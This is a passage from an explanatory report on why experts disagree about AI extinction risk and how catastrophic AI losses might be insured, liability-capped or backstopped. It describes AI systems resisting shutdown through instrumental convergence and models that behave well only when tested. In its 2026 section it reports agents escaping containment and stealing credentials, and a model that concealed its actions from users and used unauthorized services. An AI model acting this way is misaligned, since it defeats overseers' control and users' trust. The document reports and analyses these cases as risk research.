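| Two major powers are at war for at least a year | 11.5% | 40% | 2% | 0.2% |

The question about testers was the best one Rosenberg and colleagues found, but they calculated that its answer would shrink the gap between a typical pair of opponents by only about 1 percentage point out of 23, on average. Most of the shrinkage would come if testers found nothing, because the worried person would become slightly less worried. If testers did find those abilities, the gap for that pair would grow to about 30 points, because the worried person's estimate would rise sharply while the skeptic's would barely change.

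Each group trusted people like themselves. If alignment researchers changed their minds, the worried group would cut its estimate of extinction risk by three-quarters, while the skeptics would not change theirs.

These figures come from 22 people whom the organizers chose because they disagreed. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the study, recommended many of the worried participants. Participants spent about ten minutes on most of the forecasts. The worried group answered two versions of a question about how likely an existential catastrophe would be if AI killed large and growing numbers of people in separate events. They put the risk at 37 percent in the quick version and 17 percent in the one they spent an hour on. The table is a reasonable guide to what each side cares about, but its numbers are too rough to rely on individually.

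### Do skeptics know the arguments?

Many AI researchers have never studied the case for extinction, so some of their skepticism could come from unfamiliarity. To test this, Severin Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had written machine-learning papers, and got 111 responses. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports that 63 percent of respondents had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name. This is the tendency of systems with very different goals to seek the same means, such as staying switched on and acquiring resources.

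Field found two clusters of opinion among the experts surveyed. One group thought of AI as a tool that its owners control and can turn off, while the other expected advanced AI to behave more like an agent with drives of its own. Those who knew the safety literature leaned toward the second view. Among respondents familiar with scalable oversight (the study of how to supervise systems more capable than their supervisors), 15 percent agreed that people can always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41 percent of the rest.

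Field concludes that some skepticism may come more from unfamiliarity than from real disagreement. The evidence is modest. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and rejecting the claim that people overstate catastrophic risks was 0.23, so one accounts for only about 5 percent of the variation in the other. Causation could also run the other way, because people who already fear AI have more reason to read about its dangers. And most of the safety researchers in the sample came from a fellowship program that also funded the survey, which would produce some correlation by itself.

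Field also had respondents read a short passage, in most cases a warning about technology, and their views hardly changed. The skeptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's study had far more exposure, including question sessions with AI risk experts, and their final estimate of the risk was still 0.12 percent. Ignorance may explain why some researchers dismiss the subject quickly, but it can't explain why people remain unconvinced after studying it for 80 hours.

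About 77 percent of Field's respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43 percent thought people generally overstate those risks. If the same people answered both questions, at least a fifth of them held both views.

### How small differences multiply

The usual story of extinction from AI has four steps: AI systems acquire harmful goals, people fail to correct or stop them, events move too fast for society to recover, and the result kills everyone rather than just many people. Someone who gives each step a 1-in-5 chance, assuming the earlier ones have happened, gets a 0.16 percent chance of extinction, close to the skeptics' median. Someone who gives each step a 2-in-3 chance gets about 20 percent, the worried group's median. The participants didn't calculate their answers this way, but the example shows how a roughly threefold difference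 on each step can produce a more than hundredfold difference in the conclusion.

Skeptics often justify low estimates by pointing to the number of steps that would have to occur before AI caused extinction. This is fair if each step is an independent obstacle, but some of these obstacles are likely to fail together. An AI system clever enough to hide a harmful goal would probably also be hard to shut down. The probability of a later step should therefore be estimated for a system that has already got past the earlier ones.

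### Would AI systems acquire harmful goals?

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares take the most pessimistic view in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Developers train an AI system by adjusting billions of numbers until its behavior scores well, not by writing goals into it, and nobody can tell from those numbers what goals the system will pursue in new circumstances. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this with evolution, which gave people a taste for sweet food because sugar provided energy. People later invented sweeteners that provide no energy. Similarly, a system trained to be helpful might end up pursuing something that only accompanied helpfulness during training.

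Even a harmless-sounding goal could be dangerous because of instrumental convergence. A system trying to complete any large project has a reason to prevent people from switching it off, since it can't finish the project once it's off.

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, does not think intelligence brings a desire for power. He and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued in "Don't Fear the Terminator" (2019) that people want to dominate because they descend from social animals that competed for rank. They argued that AI systems, which have no such history, would want power only if someone built them to want it.

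This argument addresses the fear that AI will be ambitious like a human, but not instrumental convergence, which doesn't require ambition. A better reply is that instrumental convergence applies most strongly to a system that pursues one goal without limit and plans far ahead. Developers can also train systems to accept interruption. Several skeptics in the institute's study said nobody had given them a convincing reason to think that an AI system would find killing billions of people worthwhile.

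*Why They Disagree*, an INSEAD working paper about debates on Lex Fridman's podcast, breaks the two sides' arguments down into premises about definitions, facts, causes and morals. It traces the dispute over existential risk to beliefs about causes, in particular whether a complex system does what its designers intended or develops behavior that nobody planned. Today's systems give some support to both beliefs, since they follow most instructions well but also do things their developers tried to prevent. Yudkowsky and Soares show convincingly that harmful goals are possible, but their near-certainty about extinction also requires that nearly every way of training a very capable system lead to a lethal one, and their case for that is less convincing.

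### Could people correct or stop them?

Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that safety doesn't depend on giving AI perfect goals. Companies can restrict what a system has access to, monitor what it does, and require human approval for important actions. They also have commercial reasons to test a system on minor tasks before trusting it with major ones, and a system that took its instructions absurdly literally would fail those tests.

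That works well when a system is merely incompetent. Worried researchers fear a system that knows it is being tested, behaves well until it has more freedom, and then acts differently. They also doubt that companies will be patient. One worried participant in the institute's study pointed to strong economic and political incentives to keep advancing AI "regardless of whether alignment is solved".

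People are also delegating some of the monitoring to AI. Dawn Song, a vice president at Meta, told the Wall Street Journal that human ability alone is no longer enough to watch over AI agents (정, 2026, *AI가 AI 개발하는 시대⋯석학들 "지능 폭발, 인류 위협"*). An AI monitor can read far more than a person, but if it resembles the agent it is watching, the two may share a weakness.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which Bengio chaired and more than 100 experts helped to write, takes a middle position. When it was published in February, it said that AI systems lacked the abilities needed for a loss of control but were improving in relevant ones, such as working without supervision. It also warns that models increasingly recognize when they are being tested, which makes good test results less reassuring. It notes that experts disagree widely about how likely a loss of control is, and it does not settle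 on a probability of extinction.

### What the agents did in 2026

Later that year, AI agents took several unauthorized actions. In the most serious case, OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face in July. Then OpenAI dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. 최 (2026) reports in *AI가 AI 개발하는 시대…“지능 폭발 땐 인류 멸망”* that the model had failed to tell users what it had done, gone ahead without permission and accessed outside services without authorization.

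Skeptics had complained that the case for danger was purely theoretical. Worried researchers can now point to these events, in which AI systems got around restrictions at a company that had strong reasons to prevent it. A skeptic can reply that the Hugging Face agents were taking an assigned goal too far, not pursuing one they had invented. In the Astra case, the company found the problem and held the model back, which is how Narayanan and Kapoor would expect a normal industry to behave.

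The study's best crux was whether testers would conclude that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid deactivation outside the laboratory. Neither incident clearly meets those conditions, though the Hugging Face agents met some of them by escaping and stealing credentials. Even if all the conditions had been met, the median skeptic's estimate would have risen only to 1 percent. By the skeptics' own account, then, the events of 2026 should worry them more but still leave their estimates far below the other side's.

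I would give the most weight to the difference between the two failures. A breakout during a hacking test is good evidence of weak containment but little evidence about the model's goals. A model concealing its actions from ordinary users is a smaller incident, but it is closer to what researchers who worry about AI had predicted.

### Would there be time to respond?

A slow disaster leaves people time to notice and fix mistakes, so much of the argument is about an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems improve AI so quickly that years of progress take months or less. The mathematician I. J. Good described the idea in the 1960s, as CSET's *When AI Builds AI* recounts.

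*What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* (Chan, Winter et al., September 2026) has 22 authors, including Hinton, Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. They note that only a few thousand people now do research on the most advanced AI. Companies can run many copies of an AI system at once, so fully automating this research could add the equivalent of millions of researchers, who would then help build better AI systems.

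Whether this process speeds up or fizzles out depends on how quickly research gets harder. Let *r* be the number of times AI software doubles in efficiency when total research effort doubles. If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of computers, each doubling takes 2<sup>1/*r* − 1</sup> times as long as the one before. Suppose the first doubling takes a year:

| *r* | Each doubling, compared with the last | Time for ten doublings |
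| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | Twice as long | About 1,000 years |
| 1 | The same | 10 years |
| 2 | About 30% shorter | 3.3 years |

If *r* is 2, the tenth doubling takes about 16 days. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* compares the past growth of AI software with the growth in research effort behind it and finds that *r* is probably above 1. But that estimate measures effort by the number of human researchers, and past progress also relied on increasing computing power for experiments. If experiments are the main constraint, millions of extra researchers would spend much of their time waiting for computers.

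Tasks that AI can't do would also limit how much it could speed up research. If people still had to do a tenth of the work at their present speed, research could never go more than ten times as fast, so a year's progress would take at least five weeks.

Chan and colleagues think the feedback could overcome such obstacles but do not claim it will. InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026) reports their caveat that limited hardware, work that is hard to automate and diminishing returns could slow or prevent an intelligence explosion. The official summary warns that superintelligent systems might permanently escape human control and "act to marginalize humanity". According to 최, the paper names extinction as the extreme case. The summary does not say how likely extinction is.

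Evidence that AI has begun to automate AI research comes from the companies. Anthropic reported that AI completed 26 percent of its internal AI research and development in August with only high-level supervision, up from 1 percent five months earlier. According to CSET, some observers think a feedback loop has started in which AI speeds up its own development, while others liken AI tools to spreadsheets, which changed office work without replacing the people who directed it. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026), based on interviews with 25 researchers, found academics more skeptical of explosive progress than people at the leading AI companies. The company researchers have seen more of the latest systems, but they work in places where belief in rapid progress is common.

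Narayanan and Kapoor instead emphasize that hospitals, factories and governments take years to adopt even remarkable inventions, and are slowest where mistakes are most dangerous. This argument is strong for the economy as a whole but weaker against an intelligence explosion inside one company, because the company needs no outside customers to run its own AI researchers.

Timing accounts for much of the disagreement. Both groups in the institute's study thought it about 90 percent likely that AI would exceed human performance at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100. But the worried group's median date for AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the skeptics' was 2450. When Rosenberg and colleagues asked about the next thousand years and counted large falls in population or well-being as well as extinction, the median probabilities were 40 percent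 for the worried group and 30 percent for the skeptics.

### Could AI kill everyone?

People live on every continent, in cities, remote villages and submarines, so a disease or war that killed most of them would probably miss some. Many skeptics in the study considered this the strongest reason for a low estimate of extinction risk. The skeptics put the chance that AI would kill more than 60 percent of humanity within five years at 1 percent, about ten times their estimate for an existential catastrophe. The worried group's estimates were much closer together, at 32 percent and 25 percent. The skeptics apparently expect humanity to recover from most AI disasters, however terrible, while the worried group expects recovery to be rare.

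The possibility of survivors therefore explains only part of the gap. The groups' answers still differed by a factor of 32 on the question about 60 percent of humanity, where a few surviving villages would make no difference.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a person with a weapon would find it hard to kill everyone, but a superintelligent system might do it as a side effect. Humans have wiped out many animal species without hating them, often by taking the land they lived on. A system that covered the planet with power plants and factories could likewise make it uninhabitable. Worried participants in the study also pointed to the large mammals that disappeared from most continents after humans arrived.

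The comparison assumes that AI no longer needs people. For now, humans mine the metals, build the chips and repair the power lines, so a system that killed them would soon stop working. A commenter on the institute's summary noted that no supply chain has ever been automated from end to end. Extinction would become much more plausible if robots could maintain and expand an industrial economy. People who accept the same argument can still give very different probabilities of extinction this century, depending on whether they expect such robots by 2035 or in 2200.

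### Should present harms come first?

Some critics think the debate focuses on the wrong problems. When an open letter in March 2023 called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems, Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell responded that it focused on imaginary futures and neglected harms already happening, such as the exploitation of workers and the concentration of power in a few companies. One of Field's respondents similarly named "evil corporations using AI in unethical ways" as the most pressing risk.

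The argument that extinction risk distracts from immediate harms is mainly about priorities, and it gives no reason to think extinction is impossible. It also isn't obvious that the two concerns compete. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi ran survey experiments with more than 10,000 people and found that reading about existential risk did not make them less worried about immediate harms. But those experiments measured only public opinion, and competition is more likely in how governments and foundations divide their money.

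Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of language models, partly agrees with both camps. In "AI risk ≠ AGI risk" (2023), he argued that unreliable AI could do great damage if companies deployed it widely, even if it were far from superintelligent. Unlike extinction, such damage would lead to insurance claims.

### What numbers and signatures can tell us

People often sum up these positions with a single number called p(doom). *The Economics of p(doom)* quotes a list kept by the campaign group PauseAI, in which estimates range from 0 percent for LeCun to almost 100 percent for Yudkowsky, with Hinton and the safety researcher Paul Christiano at about 50 percent. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) points out that there is no standard method for producing these figures. The word "doom" can mean extinction, permanent loss of power or the collapse of civilization.

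Christiano's estimates differ by more than a factor of two depending on the outcome. In a 2023 post, "My views on 'doom'", he put the chance that humanity would irreversibly damage its future within ten years of building powerful AI at 46 percent. He gave 22 percent to an AI takeover and 20 percent to the death of most humans. None of these figures is for extinction. In September 2026 he said he saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term", according to Chivers (2026), *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*.

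Signed statements reveal little about how likely the signers think extinction is. In May 2023, the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton and Bengio signed it, as did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Someone could sincerely sign it whether they thought extinction had a 1 percent chance or was nearly certain. The signatures therefore can't be averaged into a forecast, but they are good evidence that concern has spread well beyond a fringe.

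People who worry about extinction from AI disagree about whether to prohibit the development of superintelligence. In October 2025, Hinton and Bengio supported a call to prohibit it until the public wants it and scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic were not among the first signatories. A month earlier, Amodei had put the chance of AI going "really, really badly" at 25 percent, but that phrase covers much more than extinction.

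Critics suspect that company leaders talk about extinction to make their products seem powerful or to invite rules that smaller rivals can't afford. Those motives may be real, but they don't explain the warnings from Hinton, who left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the danger. The company researchers who signed the September 2026 paper did so in a personal capacity. HotNews.ro's *„Nașii AI” sunt îngrijorați că tehnologia va cunoaște o „explozie” periculoasă* notes that LeCun took no part in the paper.

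Experts who give low estimates may still be concerned. Several skeptics in the institute's study objected to the label, and one said that a 1 percent risk was high. Another said that a 1 percent and a 25 percent chance of AI killing 60 percent of humanity were both "too damn high", and so saw no reason for policy to differ between them.

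## Could governments, industry pools or investors cover what insurers refuse?

When the United States first offered licenses for commercial nuclear plants, most electric utilities stayed away because they couldn't buy affordable insurance against a serious accident. Congress responded in 1957 with the Price-Anderson Act. According to *The Price-Anderson Act* (Arceneaux, Archibald and colleagues, 2021), a report for the nuclear regulator, Congress wanted to give accident victims a sure source of compensation and to remove the threat of enormous claims that was keeping private companies out. Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, treats the Act as a model for AI. Terrorism, cyberattacks and pandemics offer further precedents, some less encouraging.

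### Nuclear power

The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) explains who would pay for damage to the public from an accident at one American reactor:

| Damage to the public | Who pays |
| --- | --- |
| First $500 million | Private insurers, under a policy that each site must buy |
| Next $15 billion | The owners of all 95 covered reactors, up to $158 million per reactor |
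| Next $0.8 billion | The same owners, through a 5 percent surcharge |
| Anything above about $16.3 billion | Nobody, unless Congress votes to provide the money |

The owners have promised to pay the $15 billion after an accident, so nobody has to set the money aside beforehand. If an insurer had to keep that sum ready, and its investors wanted the 8 percent return assumed in earlier examples, it would have to charge $1.2 billion a year, or about $12.6 million per reactor. The average site paid about $1.5 million in 2025 for its $500 million policy, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*.

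The drawback is that a utility can suddenly owe $158 million for an accident at another company's plant. Victims may also have to wait, because owners owe at most $24.7 million per reactor a year. At that rate, collecting the full $15 billion would take more than six years. If claims are likely to use up more than 15 percent of the money, a federal court must approve a plan for deciding who gets paid first.

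The Act commits Congress only to consider further relief and names no source of funds, although Trout and colleagues describe the government as the third payer, after the insurers and the industry. The Fukushima disaster of 2011 released radiation from three Japanese reactors and has caused more than $90 billion of damage to the public. For a similar accident in the United States, the industry and its insurers would owe at most $47.8 billion, with reactor owners contributing separately for each of the three reactors. Victims would depend on Congress for the other $42 billion or more.

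The government makes a firmer promise to the contractors that run its own nuclear sites. It covers their entire liability, which the law limits to $16.6 billion per accident, and it can fine them for breaking safety rules. The Department of Energy (2023) says this indemnity supports safety and is cost-effective, but it was assessing its own program.

No commercial accident has used up the insurers' $500 million. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, insurers advanced living expenses to families who had left the area and paid more than 600 individuals and families for lost wages. The total came to about $71 million, half of what insurers then had available. This is good evidence that the scheme pays modest claims promptly, but it has never faced a very large one.

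In a 2025 article, Trout notes that the most nuclear cover private insurers will offer has barely risen since 1957 after inflation, even though they now keep more of the risk themselves instead of passing it to reinsurers. American Nuclear Insurers, the pool of companies that sells the policies, also applies a lifetime limit of $500 million per site, so a payout for one accident reduces what is left for the next. This record is discouraging for anyone who expects private cover for AI catastrophes to grow as insurers gather data.

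The evidence on safety is more favorable. ANI inspects each site and charges more where its engineers find greater risk. Those surcharges correlate with the NRC's reports and with a safety index kept by the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), the industry's self-regulatory body. This suggests that insurers can recognize a badly run plant, but not that they make it safer.

All other American property and liability policies exclude nuclear accidents, much as some policies now exclude AI. Unlike with AI, however, a dedicated scheme exists to pay the victims of nuclear accidents.

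### An insurer owned by its customers

Price-Anderson covers harm to the public but not damage to the plants. Since the Three Mile Island accident, the NRC has also required at least $1.06 billion of insurance at each site to pay for stabilizing and cleaning up a damaged reactor. The only insurer that provides it is Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), a mutual company owned by its customers.

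Like Price-Anderson, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL) relies partly on money it would collect after a disaster. Its *Primary Property and Decontamination Liability Insurance Policy* (2014) for a Texas plant set a premium of about $4.8 million for the year and allowed NEIL to demand up to ten times that amount in addition. The rating agency AM Best reports that NEIL aims to be able to pay for two losses at the full policy limit. Members must have an investment-grade credit rating or put up collateral, so that they can pay when asked. NEIL had never demanded these extra payments as of 2019, according to the trade publication Captive International.

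Few insurers have as much influence over their customers as Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL). Its members must also belong to the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which inspects plants and spreads good practice. Trout cites a case in which a utility ignored INPO's warnings. INPO took them to the utility's board and to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and both the chief executive and the chief operating officer lost their jobs.

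Trout and colleagues propose a mutual insurer for the developers of the most advanced AI. Its main advantage would be that developers understand this technology better than any outside insurer. If each had to help pay for the others' disasters, each would also have a reason to object to the others' carelessness. They could share the cost of safety research that no company wants to fund alone. But they would have to open their systems to inspectors who worked partly for their closest rivals.

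A mutual would be less good at supplying money. When 95 reactors share a $15 billion bill, each owes $158 million, but five AI developers would owe $3 billion each. The disaster might also frighten customers and investors away from AI, which would hurt all five developers just as they had to pay. If the cause were a weakness common to all their models, every member could face claims at once.

### Terrorism

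Before September 11, 2001, American insurers usually included terrorism in ordinary business policies at no extra charge. The attacks cost insurers $32.5 billion in 2001 dollars, out of about $80 billion in total damage. Insurers responded by excluding terrorism or raising prices steeply. At Chicago's O'Hare Airport, for example, the price per dollar of cover rose more than 275-fold, according to Trout.

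Many bank loans required borrowers to have insurance that they could no longer buy. According to Trout and colleagues, this halted construction projects and grounded airliners. They blame most of the economic damage on fear but say insurers' withdrawal added to it. In 2002, Congress created the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program. The government promised to share insurers' losses from a major attack, and insurers came back to the market.

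The program did less for safety. Trout and colleagues call it a straight subsidy, unlike Price-Anderson, and cite evidence that it created moral hazard. The program also shares only insured losses. Still, insurers have started to price the risk, charging some industries more than others, and specialist firms now model terrorist attacks. Underwriters doubt the models but think they are better than nothing.

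Silent cover for AI is free of charge too, and a sudden disaster could lead to the same rush of exclusions.

### Cyberattacks and pandemics

Insurers covered cyberattacks without a government backstop, largely by limiting what they promised to pay. In 2017, the WannaCry attack cost insurers about $60 million and NotPetya about $3 billion, yet claims on cyber policies came to only 32.4 percent of premiums that year. Trout takes this as a sign that insurers had priced such attacks well. But companies also claimed for NotPetya under other kinds of policy, so the figure overstates how prepared the industry was.

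Customers would still bear most of the worst losses. The CrowdStrike outage of 2024 cost insurers between $0.4 billion and $1.5 billion, at most 28 percent of what it cost Fortune 500 companies alone. Trout cites one forecast that American insurers would lose $30 billion in a once-in-250-years cyber disaster, and another of an attack that would cost the American economy $1.1 trillion over five years. The forecasts concern different events, but the gap between them suggests how much exclusions and policy limits leave uncovered. Whether the insurance has made companies more secure is still in dispute.

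Life insurers came through COVID-19 fairly well because they model epidemics and some regulators make them hold capital against one. Property insurers had not foreseen long lockdowns. Many believed their policies excluded pandemics, but they lost in court and had to pay businesses that had closed. Insurance could not have encouraged much prevention, because a restaurant owner can do little to stop a pandemic, whereas AI developers have far more control over the risk they create.

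Cyber claims also jumped in 2020 and 2021 as criminals took advantage of people working from home. Trout blames the pandemic for this, which is generous to the insurers, since criminals always look for new openings and a good model of cyber risk should allow for that.

Trout concludes that insurers price dangers competently once they recognize them but fail badly when they don't. It is easier to tell the two cases apart in hindsight. Terrorists had already caused losses of hundreds of millions of dollars before 2001, and American insurers had hardly reacted. Insurers today have recognized AI as a danger, but they could still be surprised by which policies they have to pay out on.

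### Six ways to deal with a shared AI failure

Leung and colleagues compare six arrangements for the failure of a model that many companies use. The table lists the arrangements in the order the team expects them to develop.

| Arrangement | What it makes easier | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Developers promise to pay some of their customers' legal costs | Predicting the cost of copyright and similar claims | The promises are narrow and do nothing about correlation |
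| Customers keep a second supplier | Correlation | The backup may exist only on paper |
| Companies form a mutual or another jointly owned insurer | Cost, because members pay for routine losses themselves | Members need similar risks |
| Insurers form a reinsurance pool | Correlation and cost | It is hard to say who belongs in the pool |
| Investors buy catastrophe bonds | Size | No agreed trigger |
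| Government provides a backstop | Size | The highest moral hazard, and political resistance |

The first two options in the table already exist. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all make contractual promises of this kind, and any company can sign up with a second supplier. A second supplier is also the only option that directly reduces the loss, while the rest mostly change who pays for it.

Leung and colleagues overstate how well reinsurance pools deal with correlated losses. Suppose ten insurers would each owe $1 billion if the same model failed. If they pooled their losses, each would still owe $1 billion. A pool helps if the claims fall unevenly on its members, if it has built up reserves over many years, or if it brings in capital from elsewhere.

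None of these arrangements automatically supplies the missing data. A mutual could require its members to report every serious incident, including near misses. Trout and colleagues suggest that a government could share summary scores from its classified tests, such as tests of how much a model helps someone build a biological weapon. Private insurers could not run those tests themselves.

### How a catastrophe bond would pay

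Catastrophe bonds bring in money from investors outside the insurance industry. Suppose an insurer wants $1 billion of protection for three years. Investors put $1 billion into a trust, which holds it in safe assets, and the insurer pays them a yearly premium on top of the interest. If the disaster defined in the contract happens, the insurer receives the $1 billion to pay claims. Otherwise the investors get their money back after three years. The insurer doesn't have to worry about whether investors can pay, because the trust already has the money.

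That security is expensive. At the odds and rate of return in the earlier $500 billion example, the insurer would pay $81 million a year for protection with an expected payout of $1 million. Trout and colleagues estimate that catastrophe bonds provide only about 0.5 percent of cyber cover, and the expense helps explain why. Investors might want an even higher return for covering AI, because a disaster that wiped out their bond could also cause heavy losses on their technology shares.

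The contract must also define the disaster. A bond for natural disasters can use a physical measurement, such as the strength of an earthquake, which everyone can check and nobody can manipulate. Leung and colleagues attribute the absence of AI bonds to the lack of an accepted equivalent. They mention outages, withdrawn updates, suspended models and total claims as candidates, and each could go wrong:

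| Trigger | When it might pay for little harm | When it might miss great harm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A model is offline for 24 hours | Customers switch to their backups | The model stays online and gives wrong answers |
| A developer withdraws an update | The developer acts before anyone suffers | The developer denies the fault |
| A developer or regulator suspends a model | The suspension is a precaution | The harm is over before anyone acts |
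| Insured claims pass $5 billion | Unlikely | Most policies exclude AI |

Insurers call this kind of mismatch basis risk. A trigger based on claims reduces it for the insurer, but courts might take years to decide how much the insurer owed, and the investors' money would be locked up until then. Other triggers would be open to abuse. A developer that used such a bond to insure itself could collect $1 billion by withdrawing its own model.

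Some people hope that trading in AI catastrophe bonds would reveal how likely a disaster is, because investors would bet on what they knew. Trout and colleagues see limits to this, because developers know far more about their systems than investors do, and someone would still have to carry out a costly assessment before selling the bond.

### Combining the layers

Trout and colleagues propose combining several of these arrangements. Private insurers would pay first, a developers' mutual and catastrophe bonds would add more, and the government would pay what was left. They don't say how much each should pay. To use invented figures, if a disaster led to $100 billion in claims and insurers paid $10 billion, the mutual $20 billion and bondholders $5 billion, the government would owe $65 billion.

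The insurers' share would be small, but it would give them a reason to inspect AI systems, and they already have staff who can process claims. The government could charge for its share in advance. A fair fee would be $65 million a year if this disaster had a 1-in-1,000 chance of happening each year, or $650 million if the chance were 1 in 100. Trout would use expert forecasts to set such a fee.

A government could also demand security measures and greater openness in return for its promise of cover. It would have much less bargaining power after a disaster, because victims and companies would need help immediately.

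Trout and colleagues add that Price-Anderson has earned the American government a modest profit. This is weak evidence that its fees have been high enough, because anyone who insures rare disasters makes a profit until one happens.

### The case against a government backstop

Critics of Price-Anderson consider it an unjustified subsidy, because nuclear companies do not bear the full cost of the worst accidents. The size of the subsidy depends on how likely those accidents are. If the United States had a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of an accident like Fukushima, the expected damage above the liability limit would be about $42 million a year. If the chance were 1 in 100, it would be about $420 million. The subsidy in an AI backstop would be harder to estimate, because there is less evidence about how likely the worst AI accidents are.

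Supporters reply that the Act has cost taxpayers little and compensates victims faster and with more certainty than ordinary lawsuits would. The nuclear industry also regards the Act's liability limits as essential for building new reactors. That argument is weaker for AI, since developers have built and sold powerful systems without such protection. The better argument for an AI backstop is that it could prevent a collapse of insurance after a disaster, like the one in 2001.

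Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, asks why the public should cover the risks of a private technology. Governments compensate people injured by vaccines partly because widespread vaccination benefits everyone. Some uses of AI, such as finding new drugs, may offer comparable benefits, but it is difficult to make that case for an automated sales agent.

A backstop could also weaken developers' incentives, because a company whose losses are capped has less reason to prevent disasters that would exceed the cap. Trout replies that bankruptcy already limits what a company can lose. If a developer worth $50 billion causes a $200 billion disaster, unlimited liability costs it only $50 billion. If the law instead capped its liability at $100 billion and required it to insure the full amount, the developer would have to pay for twice as much of the risk, through its premiums, before anything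 went wrong.

This reply works only if the insurance is compulsory and the cap exceeds what the company could pay on its own. With a cap of $10 billion, the same developer would be better off than under unlimited liability and would probably take less care. Developers and insurers could also pay part of the losses in the government's layer. In the earlier example, the private layers stopped at $35 billion. If the industry owed 20 percent of losses above that, a $200 billion disaster would cost it another $33 billion, and every further billion would cost it $200 million.

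Government cover would expose taxpayers to disasters they did nothing to cause. Trout and colleagues reply that taxpayers are already exposed, since the government would end up paying for a rescue anyway.

That is a strong argument for planning ahead, but a written promise affects companies differently from an unwritten one. Managers who hope for a bailout can't be sure it will come, or that it won't ruin their shareholders. A guarantee removes that doubt, and unless its fee rises with the danger, managers may take risks they would otherwise have avoided.

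### Losses too large for a state

The United States could finance an enormous loss by borrowing. COVID-19 cost Americans about $20 trillion by the broader estimate. Interest on that sum at 3 percent would be $600 billion a year, or about 2 percent of GDP. The government would need less than the full $20 trillion, because more than $10 trillion of it was damage to health, including early deaths, for which governments rarely compensate families in full.

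A small country could not borrow on that scale, and the AI system that harmed it might belong to a company abroad. Tran argues that no single state could cope with the consequences of catastrophic AI harms. Countries could agree to share the cost, though rivalry over AI makes this harder. The nuclear precedent is also discouraging, since an international convention would add at most about $57 million after an accident in the United States, compared with $16.3 billion from American insurers and reactor owners.

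Even a rich government would face the same limit as an insurer if the economy were in ruins. It could print enough money to honor every claim, but prices would rise and each payment would replace less of what people had lost. A government that had lost control of its computers to an AI system might be unable to send payments at all, and after human extinction nobody would be alive to receive them.

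## Can developers be made to pay for a risk that cannot be insured?

Nobody could pay for the worst AI disasters after they happened, but a developer could pay beforehand for the risk of causing one. That would give the company a financial reason to be careful while it still had money to lose. Ordinary lawsuits provide too little incentive when the possible harm exceeds everything the company owns. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem, after the title of a 1986 paper by Steven Shavell.

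Suppose a company worth $20 billion has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of causing a $1 trillion loss. The expected harm is $1 billion a year. But the company can't lose more than $20 billion, so its expected loss is $20 million a year, or 2 percent of the harm. If a safety measure costing $100 million a year would remove the danger, society would gain a net $900 million a year, but the company would lose a net $80 million, so it has no financial reason to adopt the measure.

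But bankruptcy also slightly encourages spending on safety, because the company would lose that money anyway if the disaster happened. If the odds of disaster are 1 in 1,000, each dollar spent on safety effectively costs the owners 99.9 cents, compared with 50 cents at even odds. The discount is therefore negligible for rare catastrophes.

Companies seem to respond to these incentives. Trout cites research on environmental damage, including Judson Boomhower's study of oil and gas drilling, as evidence that firms take less care when bankruptcy protects them and that compulsory insurance can help.

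### What developers could pay in 2026

In mid-2025 Trout asked whether a sudden bill for $20 billion, about the most that insurance could cover, would bankrupt the leading AI developers. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could clearly pay it, since each had net assets in the hundreds of billions. OpenAI and Anthropic might have needed their investors to rescue them. OpenAI was valued at $300 billion but had reportedly lost $5 billion in 2024 on revenue of $3.7 billion. Anthropic was valued at about $60 billion and had annualized revenue of about $2 billion.

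Both companies have grown enormously since then. OpenAI is seeking $30 billion in funding at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, according to Reuters' *OpenAI targets $30 billion funding at $1.4 trillion valuation* (September 2026). Anthropic's annualized revenue topped $65 billion at the end of July, according to Reuters' *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion* (August 2026), which relies on a single source. Either company could probably now survive a $20 billion liability, though neither figure shows how much cash the company has.

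A company's valuation depends on future profits, which a disaster would put in doubt, so victims could not count on the full amount for compensation. If OpenAI caused a $1 trillion loss and its value fell by 90 percent, from $1.4 trillion to $140 billion, the remainder could pay for only 14 percent of the damage. Shareholders would also have lost the other $1.26 trillion, which gives them a strong reason to prevent the disaster even though victims would receive none of that money. The judgment-proof calculation omits this incentive because it includes only what a company would pay in damages.

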